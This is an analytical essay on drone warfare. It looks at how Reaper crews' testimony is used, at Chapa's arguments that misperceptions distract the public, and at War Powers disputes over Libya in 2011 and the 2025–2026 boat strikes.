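| Distance makes crews detached | Colonel Scott Brenton, a Reaper pilot, felt no emotional attachment to the enemy | Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator, found it hard to guide a shot at a man he had watched with his family |
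| The job is mostly boredom | McCurley followed one man for sixty days and felt he was turning into a zombie | Another operator described unlimited patience, always "watching, waiting" |
| Going home every day is a strain | One operator found the drive home worse than the drive to work | Callahan said crews learn early to put such things away |

Jevglevskaja and Galliott concluded that generalizing from such accounts is a fallacy. They thought operators who reject the video-game comparison probably outnumber those who accept it, but even that is weak evidence about crews as a whole, because the operators who spoke either chose to or were chosen by someone else.

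Testimony can still correct some errors, because one good witness can refute a claim about all crews. In 2014, Chapa argued that a single case of post-traumatic stress in a crew member would show that sitting at a screen is not enough to cut a person off from reality. His argument is sound if, as he assumes, video games do not cause the disorder. But memoirs and press interviews cannot show how many crews are detached, or how often they are wrong, because that requires selecting a sample of people to ask. Alex Edney-Browne is more hopeful than Chapa and thinks the public accounts may hold for a wider group of operators. She has a case about what the job can do to a person, but she does not establish how common those effects are.

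Longer research with serving crews gives a more accurate picture. Peter Lee spent an extended time with British Reaper personnel, and Jevglevskaja and Galliott report that he found some apparently unaffected, some significantly affected, and most in between. Some flew for more than five years without obvious trouble, while others were exhausted after two years or less, and Lee did not know why. While watching on a screen as a crew killed enemy fighters, he suddenly smelled burnt flesh and disinfectant, as he had when he cared for the wounded in Cyprus in 2003. He also recorded the story of a pilot who refused to fire on an armed man leaving a Taliban compound because the pilot thought the man was probably a farmer. The strike had every approval, and the controller on the ground berated the pilot for putting troops at risk.

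A press interview would rarely produce this range of reactions, because an editor has little use for the people in the middle.

### Chapa's own account

In 2022 Chapa followed his own advice and published *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* The book combines crews' stories with arguments about whether someone in no physical danger can be a warrior, and when killing is justified. He rejected both popular pictures of crews, writing that, with some exceptions, they are emotionally engaged in their work "yet not ravaged by PTSD". He also replaced "phronetic distance", his 2021 term for the distance between judgment and its effects, with the plainer "judgment gap".

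Reviewers mostly thought the book corrected the record. Christopher Coyne, an economist who reviewed it for the Independent Institute, was convinced that drone pilots do not generally treat war as a video game. Christine Sixta Rinehart, a political scientist, wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral* that the book was most valuable as a primary source from an experienced pilot. Captain Christopher Kuennen, an Air Force officer, praised the concept of the judgment gap and thought it also applied to missile defense and cyber operations. His only regret, in a 2023 review also titled *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, was that Chapa had spent so much of the book on the past.

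Reviewers complained mainly about what he left out. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022), found the book well informed but "somewhat self-serving", with conclusions that "feel preordained", and thought he had avoided asking whether remote weapons encourage leaders to fight more wars. Rinehart wanted to know whether the United States had used its drones ethically in the war on terror. She also wanted more about sensor operators, who guide the weapons and get far less attention than pilots.

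One would expect these gaps in a book by a serving pilot. Chapa knew what it was like to fly the aircraft and had good reason to defend the people who did. He was less able to judge the sensor operator's job, and as a serving officer he could not easily assess the policy in public.

### The limits of crew testimony

Several of the best-known former crew members became critics. Spiegel International (2013) profiled Bryant, who flew his first mission over Iraq at 20 and was later diagnosed with PTSD. Power's *Confessions of a Drone Warrior* told his story in *GQ*, with a headline about how he could not always tell what he was hitting. Heather Linebaugh, another former sensor operator, wrote in the *Guardian* that the deaths she had seen played in her head like a video on repeat. Chapa's complaint that a few people have come to speak for everyone applies especially to Bryant. But Bryant spoke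 about his work, as Chapa was asking crews to do, and if more of them speak, some will agree with Bryant.

In *Fetishised Data* (2018), Michelle Bentley studied online interviews with current and former pilots and argued that the way the media present their testimony turns it into a kind of fetish. The testimony can then reinforce the images of remote war that the pilots wanted to correct.

Official accounts have the opposite bias. In 2017, Chapa recommended short Air Force videos in which crews described the war against the Islamic State. They covered the first air strikes in northern Iraq, a strike on an armored car bomb in Syria, and the campaign that drove the group from the city of Manbij. The Air Force chose the missions and the speakers, and it was unlikely to choose a crew that had killed the wrong people. Memoirs can raise similar suspicions. *Don’t believe the dangerous myths of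 ‘Drone Warrior’*, from the antiwar group World Beyond War, called Velicovich's book "at worst" military propaganda meant to ease doubts and help recruitment, though an antiwar group has its own reasons to dislike the book.

Secrecy limits what even willing crew members can say, especially about the most disputed strikes. They may not discuss details of their work with people who lack a clearance, and some who wrote books complained that the government took longer to review a manuscript than they had taken to write it. The Japan Times (2022) described Kevin Larson, a Reaper pilot who had launched at least 188 strikes in 650 combat missions. He kept a thank-you note from the CIA director on his refrigerator and would not say what it was for.

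Some former crew members have described how the government picks its targets. In evidence to the British Parliament, the legal charity Reprieve quoted one who said they were really going after phones, not people. Usually, though, a crew knows far more about the strike than about the reasons for it, and may not even know whom it has killed. In August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a parked vehicle in Kabul, and General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called it a "righteous strike". According to Coffee or Die, military investigators found within weeks that the target was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and that the others killed were all his relatives. The suspicious containers in the video had held water. Interviewing the crew that evening would only have spread the mistake, even if they had answered honestly.

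People on the ground are witnesses too, but when Chapa writes of "first-hand accounts", he means accounts of what crews do and feel. Coyne's review quotes David Rohde, a journalist whom the Taliban held for seven months, on how terrifying it was to hear a drone circling and not know whom it was following. Randle had interviewed a relative of a man killed at Datta Khel, but Chapa mentions Randle's post only for its false remark about "squirters".

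In 2014, Chapa warned citizens not to submit to an "omniscient technocracy" by assuming that people with access to the secrets must know best. By that standard, nobody should treat a pilot's word as final, and in 2017 he was asking for crews to join a conversation rather than end it. But he also described them there as the people who know "all — or most". That is true of what happens in the ground station, but in Kabul the family's neighbors were better placed to know who had died.

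His view of the literature has since softened. In 2025, Chapa wrote that biases and misconceptions had plagued it from the beginning but that researchers had worked through these early problems. He credited more government openness, work across disciplines and a wider range of contributors, and did not single out crews. When he appeared on the podcast Prosthetic Gods after retiring from the Air Force, the advertised subjects included autonomous weapons and the psychological burden of remote combat, but not the press or crews' silence.

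## What do the misperceptions do to democratic oversight of force?

In his 2017 essay, Chapa writes that misunderstandings about drones "distract the populace" from proper reflection on the ethics of remote weapons and modern war. He never uses the phrase "democratic oversight," but if he is right, the misunderstandings damage more than the crews' reputations, because citizens who argue about the wrong things can do little to check how their government uses force. He offers little evidence that this happened. The American strikes on suspected drug boats since 2025 also complicate his argument, because they have continued even though their critics in Congress argue about law and presidential power, as he wanted people to do.

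### The argument in steps

Chapa leaves half of the argument unsaid. It goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens judge their government's use of force through public debate (implied).
2. That debate needs an accurate picture of the weapons and the people who use them (implied).
3. False stories fix attention on the aircraft and crews, which have become "emblematic" of wider worries about asymmetric war and counterterrorism (stated).
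4. People then neglect harder questions about sovereignty, presidential power and the killing of a country's own citizens (stated).

He illustrates the neglect by pairing easy questions with harder ones:

| Easy question | His answer | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Do Predator and Reaper pilots suffer from PTSD? | Yes, at rates similar to other airmen | What did learning this do to the public's view of the crews? |
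| Do drone strikes break US law in a way that other air strikes do not? | No | What should the law say about violating another state's sovereignty? Do weak states have the same rights as strong ones? How far may a president go against citizens who take up arms? |
| Do some Americans object to these aircraft but not to traditional airpower? | Yes | Why did this weapon make people doubt air strikes and targeted killing in general? |

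In his 2014 journal article, Chapa had already told readers to concentrate on big questions rather than little ones. His big questions then were mostly about the drone itself, such as whether it lets a crew reliably tell friend from foe. By 2017, several were about policy. He answers none of the harder ones, which take up a few paragraphs near the end of an essay mostly about what other people have said about drones.

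Chapa's claim that false stories crowd out harder questions needs evidence, because people can believe a false story about drone crews and still care about sovereignty. For example, Justin Randle's blog post, the source of the false story about "squirters", was mostly about the kind of strike Chapa wanted people to discuss.

Chapa's remedy of having crews talk more also fits this problem badly, because a Reaper pilot has no special knowledge of whether a president may order a killing in Yemen.

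### "The context, not the weapon"

Chapa noticed that people who call drone strikes illegal always add a qualifier, such as "beyond the battlefield" or "against US citizens". He concluded that if such strikes are illegal, "it is because of the context, not the weapon". This is right for a single strike, because if it is unlawful to kill a particular man in a particular village with a Reaper, it is just as unlawful with an F-16.

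The distinction helps to sort arguments, but the weapon can still be partly responsible for the context in which it is used. A government may choose to strike in a country only because it can do so without sending anyone there. American officials under two presidents have also argued that a law limiting the use of force does not apply where American forces are in little danger.

### Moral hazard

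In his chapter for E-International Relations, Chapa fairly restates John Kaag and Sarah Kreps's moral hazard argument. Voters in a democracy are likely to reject military action that gets their own troops killed. If leaders can use force without that risk, they may have strong political reasons to do so even when they have strong moral reasons not to. Chapa adds that low risk may also tempt leaders to strike outside recognized war zones.

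In 2014, Chapa had replied that the argument assumes a war fought only with RPAs. A president who sends troops to Afghanistan with Predators overhead, he argued, will still face serious consequences for the decision. He allowed that the argument might hold for some future conflict, but in an essay for CIMSEC the same year he wrote that there had not yet been a drone-only war and might never be one.

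Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia were the obvious counterexamples. In a footnote to the journal article, Chapa relied on the 2001 authorization. In a footnote to the CIMSEC essay, he went further and argued that every strike under that authorization was against someone who posed an imminent threat to the United States, so the strikes were self-defense and "therefore involved risk".

This reply fails because Congress's authorization of force against those behind the September 11 attacks does not show that each person killed years later was about to attack. Also, Kaag and Kreps were worried about the risk of carrying out the strike, because that is what voters would punish. In another footnote, Chapa conceded that their argument was one of the stronger ones and called it well grounded in the just war tradition.

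But their argument also applies to cruise missiles and high-flying bombers, which make force politically easier to use too. And it is a prediction about how leaders behave, so it needs evidence from actual cases.

### Libya, 2011

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from taking the country to war on their own. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorization must report this to Congress within 48 hours, and then has 60 days to get approval or withdraw them. The law does not define "hostilities". According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the House committee behind the law chose the word because it seemed somewhat broader than "armed conflict". In 1975 the executive branch gave Congress a narrower definition, which required American units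 to be exchanging fire with an enemy.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on the American part in NATO's air campaign in Libya ran out on May 20, 2011. The White House continued the operations and told Congress that they were not hostilities. In a report quoted by The Washington Times (2011), it said they involved no ground troops, no sustained fighting and no American casualties "or a serious threat thereof".

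The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, relied on four factors together:

- The mission was limited, with American forces supporting their NATO allies.
- American forces faced little danger.
- The fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- The military means were modest, and included only "limited strikes by Predator unmanned aerial vehicles".

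He said the legal conclusion might have been different if any one of these had been missing. So low risk was only one of the reasons for setting the limit aside.

Koh also argued that the Congress of 1973 cared mainly about the safety of American forces and about wars they could not easily leave. He denied that this made him indifferent to foreign deaths. But if danger to Americans counts most, the law restrains a president least when only people on the other side are dying, and Kaag and Kreps thought restraint was already weakest in those cases.

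The drones also made the government's legal position harder to defend. The reporter Charlie Savage told PBS that officials had considered stopping armed drone strikes after May 20, because without direct American strikes it would be easier to deny that these were hostilities. They decided against it. Koh then had to explain in writing, in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), that American forces were in an "armed conflict" under international law. He maintained that this did not amount to hostilities of the kind that start the War Powers clock, although the House committee had meant "hostilities" to be the broader term.

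Members of Congress were divided. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the committee, agreed with the White House and said, "No American is being shot at." But as Just Security recounts, his committee later approved language stating that the operations, specifically including precision strikes by unmanned aircraft, were hostilities.

Low risk to troops gives a president a better argument for ignoring the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, but presidents were getting around the limit long before the Predator, and in much bloodier fights. Koh's own examples include Grenada in 1983, where nearly twenty Americans died and the Reagan administration did not acknowledge hostilities under the law.

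### The boat strikes, 2025–2026

On September 2, 2025, the Trump administration began lethal strikes on people it accused of smuggling drugs by sea in the Caribbean, and later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the 60-day period under the War Powers Resolution ended on November 3. By then, 15 strikes had killed at least 65 people.

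The administration did not stop the strikes. T. Elliot Gaiser, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a few lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. According to the Daily Herald, he said the administration would seek neither an extension nor Congress's approval. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, a senior official said most of the strikes came from unmanned aircraft launched from naval vessels, which flew too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. The official said that even at its broadest, the law was about "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way".

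This official relied almost entirely on one factor, where Koh had needed four. The boat campaign is also close to the RPA-only conflict that Chapa doubted would ever happen.

Just Security raised two objections to the administration's position. First, the administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which is hard to reconcile with denying hostilities. Second, presidents of both parties had reported strikes as hostilities when no American was in danger, including President Clinton's 1998 cruise missile attack in Afghanistan. But a president gives up very little by reporting a strike that is over in a day, because it ends long before the 60 days run out. The boat strikes went on long enough for the definition of hostilities to matter.

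A crewed aircraft would also be fairly safe from a smuggler's boat, and the same official could have made nearly the same argument about it, so it would be too simple to blame the drone. Chapa could fairly say that the problem is the mismatch between the two sides and a president's willingness to use it. Officials did treat the safety of American forces as a reason why Congress's time limit did not apply, but their legal argument does not show that the president ordered the strikes because the risk was low.

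Congress has not stopped the campaign. Attempts in the Senate failed, and in December 2025 the House rejected a resolution from the Democrat Gregory Meeks. It would have removed American forces "from hostilities" with groups in the Western Hemisphere that the president had designated as terrorists, according to CBS News' *House Democrats to force war powers votes as Trump teases strikes*. NOTUS reported that passing it would have forced the administration to begin winding down the campaign. That was uncertain, though, because an administration that denies there are any hostilities could claim the resolution did not apply to it.

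Meeks and three other senior Democrats introduced a new war powers resolution on the first anniversary of the campaign, by which time at least 227 people had died, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026). *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported another strike on November 30. By early December, at least 248 people had died, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

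Congress treated the 2026 war with Iran differently. In June, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that both chambers had voted to end it. The Senate backed away from a second resolution the next day, after President Trump criticized the first vote, according to NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026). Trump called the votes "meaningless". During a House debate in July, PBS reported, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee read out the names of 18 American service members who had died in the war.

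Congress resisted the Iran war, which was killing Americans, and let the low-risk strikes continue, as the moral hazard argument predicts. But the Iran war was also far larger, and it was raising fuel prices before an election. And in 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for the Saudi campaign in Yemen, where few Americans were in danger, though Trump vetoed the resolution. American deaths probably make Congress more willing to act, but other factors clearly do too.

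### What Americans think of the strikes

Lushenko and Carter (2024), in *US drone warfare faces questions of legitimacy, study of military chaplains shows*, did not find Americans unusually suspicious of drone strikes. One might expect such suspicion if false images of crews had seriously distorted public debate. Lushenko and Carter compared how people judged strikes that differed in purpose and in who restrained them. A tactical strike destroys something on a battlefield, while a strategic strike kills a terrorist leader to bring down his organization. The restraint could be the government's own targeting standards or the approval of an international body.

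American citizens saw strategic strikes without outside oversight as the most legitimate, the pattern that most worries Kaag and Kreps. Civilian casualties made people less content with the government's own standards and more inclined to want international approval. Lushenko and Carter give no percentages, so the size of either effect is unclear.

They also surveyed US Army chaplains, who advise commanders on moral questions. Unlike the public, the chaplains saw the strategic strikes as illegitimate and preferred tightly constrained strikes on a battlefield. But they supported even the battlefield strikes less than one would expect from people who thought them legitimate. Many questioned whether the strikes were legal, whether the intelligence behind them was sound, and whether the strikes violated the target country's territory.

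The chaplains were more critical of the distant strikes than the public was. This gives some support to Chapa's belief that civilians and the military see remote warfare differently, but not to his explanation, since greater familiarity with the military did not make people more comfortable with the strikes. Chaplains also have moral training that most soldiers lack, so they may not represent the rest of the Army.

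None of this tests whether false beliefs about crews affect democratic oversight. A direct test would be to give some people an accurate description of a Reaper crew and others a description that makes the work sound like a video game, and then ask both groups about sovereignty and presidential power. Chapa would expect the first group to take more interest in those questions. It is at least as likely that most people in both groups would care little about them, which would fit John Yoo's remark about how little drone strikes trouble Americans.

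### What the government discloses

Secrecy obstructs oversight more directly than a mistaken idea about slang does. Chapa recognized part of this problem in 2014. He thought the United States could help set international norms for remote weapons, as it had for nuclear ones, but that nobody abroad could judge how responsibly it used remote weapons while its program stayed behind a "heavy veil".

The lack of figures weakened his own case. He cited an estimate that twentieth-century wars killed ten civilians for every combatant, and compared it with a ratio for drone strikes that was certainly below 0.5 and perhaps as low as 0.08. But he admitted that no one could calculate a precise rate. The comparison is also poor because it sets whole wars against selected air strikes. Strikes by crewed aircraft on similar targets would be a fairer standard.

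In July 2016, President Obama ordered the government to publish a yearly count of its strikes outside active war zones, with the numbers of combatants and civilians killed. President Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019 and left the rest of the order in place. Congress had already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year, but that requirement did not cover the CIA, so the revocation ended official figures for some of the strikes the public knew least about.

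The boat strikes involve a different kind of secrecy. The military announces strikes and the number of dead, so newspapers can keep a running total, but it has kept the legal reasoning from the public. Trump has said that the drugs on each boat destroyed would have killed 25,000 Americans. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the Justice Department's secret opinion relies on another theory, that the drugs are a lawful military target because selling them raises money, and that the people on the boat count as collateral damage.

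From mid-November 2025, members of Congress and their staff could read the opinion. One senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, which describes the group's lawsuit to make the opinion public. In May 2026, the U.S. government (2026) was still arguing in court that it could withhold the whole document, partly because it was confidential legal advice to the president and contained classified facts.

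A citizen could know exactly how a drone crew works and still be unable to judge this campaign, because the government's stated reason for the killing may not be its legal justification.

### Whether alarm about drones helped

Chapa treats the alarm over drones as a distraction, but his last two questions suggest it was also useful. He asks why this weapon was the "catalyst" that made many people doubt targeted killing and aerial bombardment in general. If drones were the catalyst, the alarm over them led people to the broader questions he wanted them to consider.

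There are signs that misperceptions about drones led to some public scrutiny of the use of force. In March 2013, four years before Chapa's essay, Senator Rand Paul spoke in the Senate for almost thirteen hours to demand that the Obama administration say whether it could kill an American citizen on American soil with a drone. Chapa lists the limits of executive power over citizens who take up arms among the questions the public had neglected. Paul raised a version of that question because the idea of a drone overhead frightened people. A fighter jet could also have carried out such a killing, so the word "drone" was arguably a distraction, but it got the question asked on national television.

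The alarm may also have contributed to the 2016 order, which followed years of criticism of the strikes. By 2019 the government no longer had to publish the count, and the revocation drew much less attention than Paul's speech had.

Chapa could answer that the boat strikes came too late to test his claim. If the literature has improved as much as he now thinks, the debate over the boats may be better because people know more. But that would mean a better debate has so far done little to restrain the president. In their September 2026 statement, Meeks and his colleagues accuse the administration of executing people without due process, a credible security justification or congressional approval. They do not mention drones or the people who fly them.
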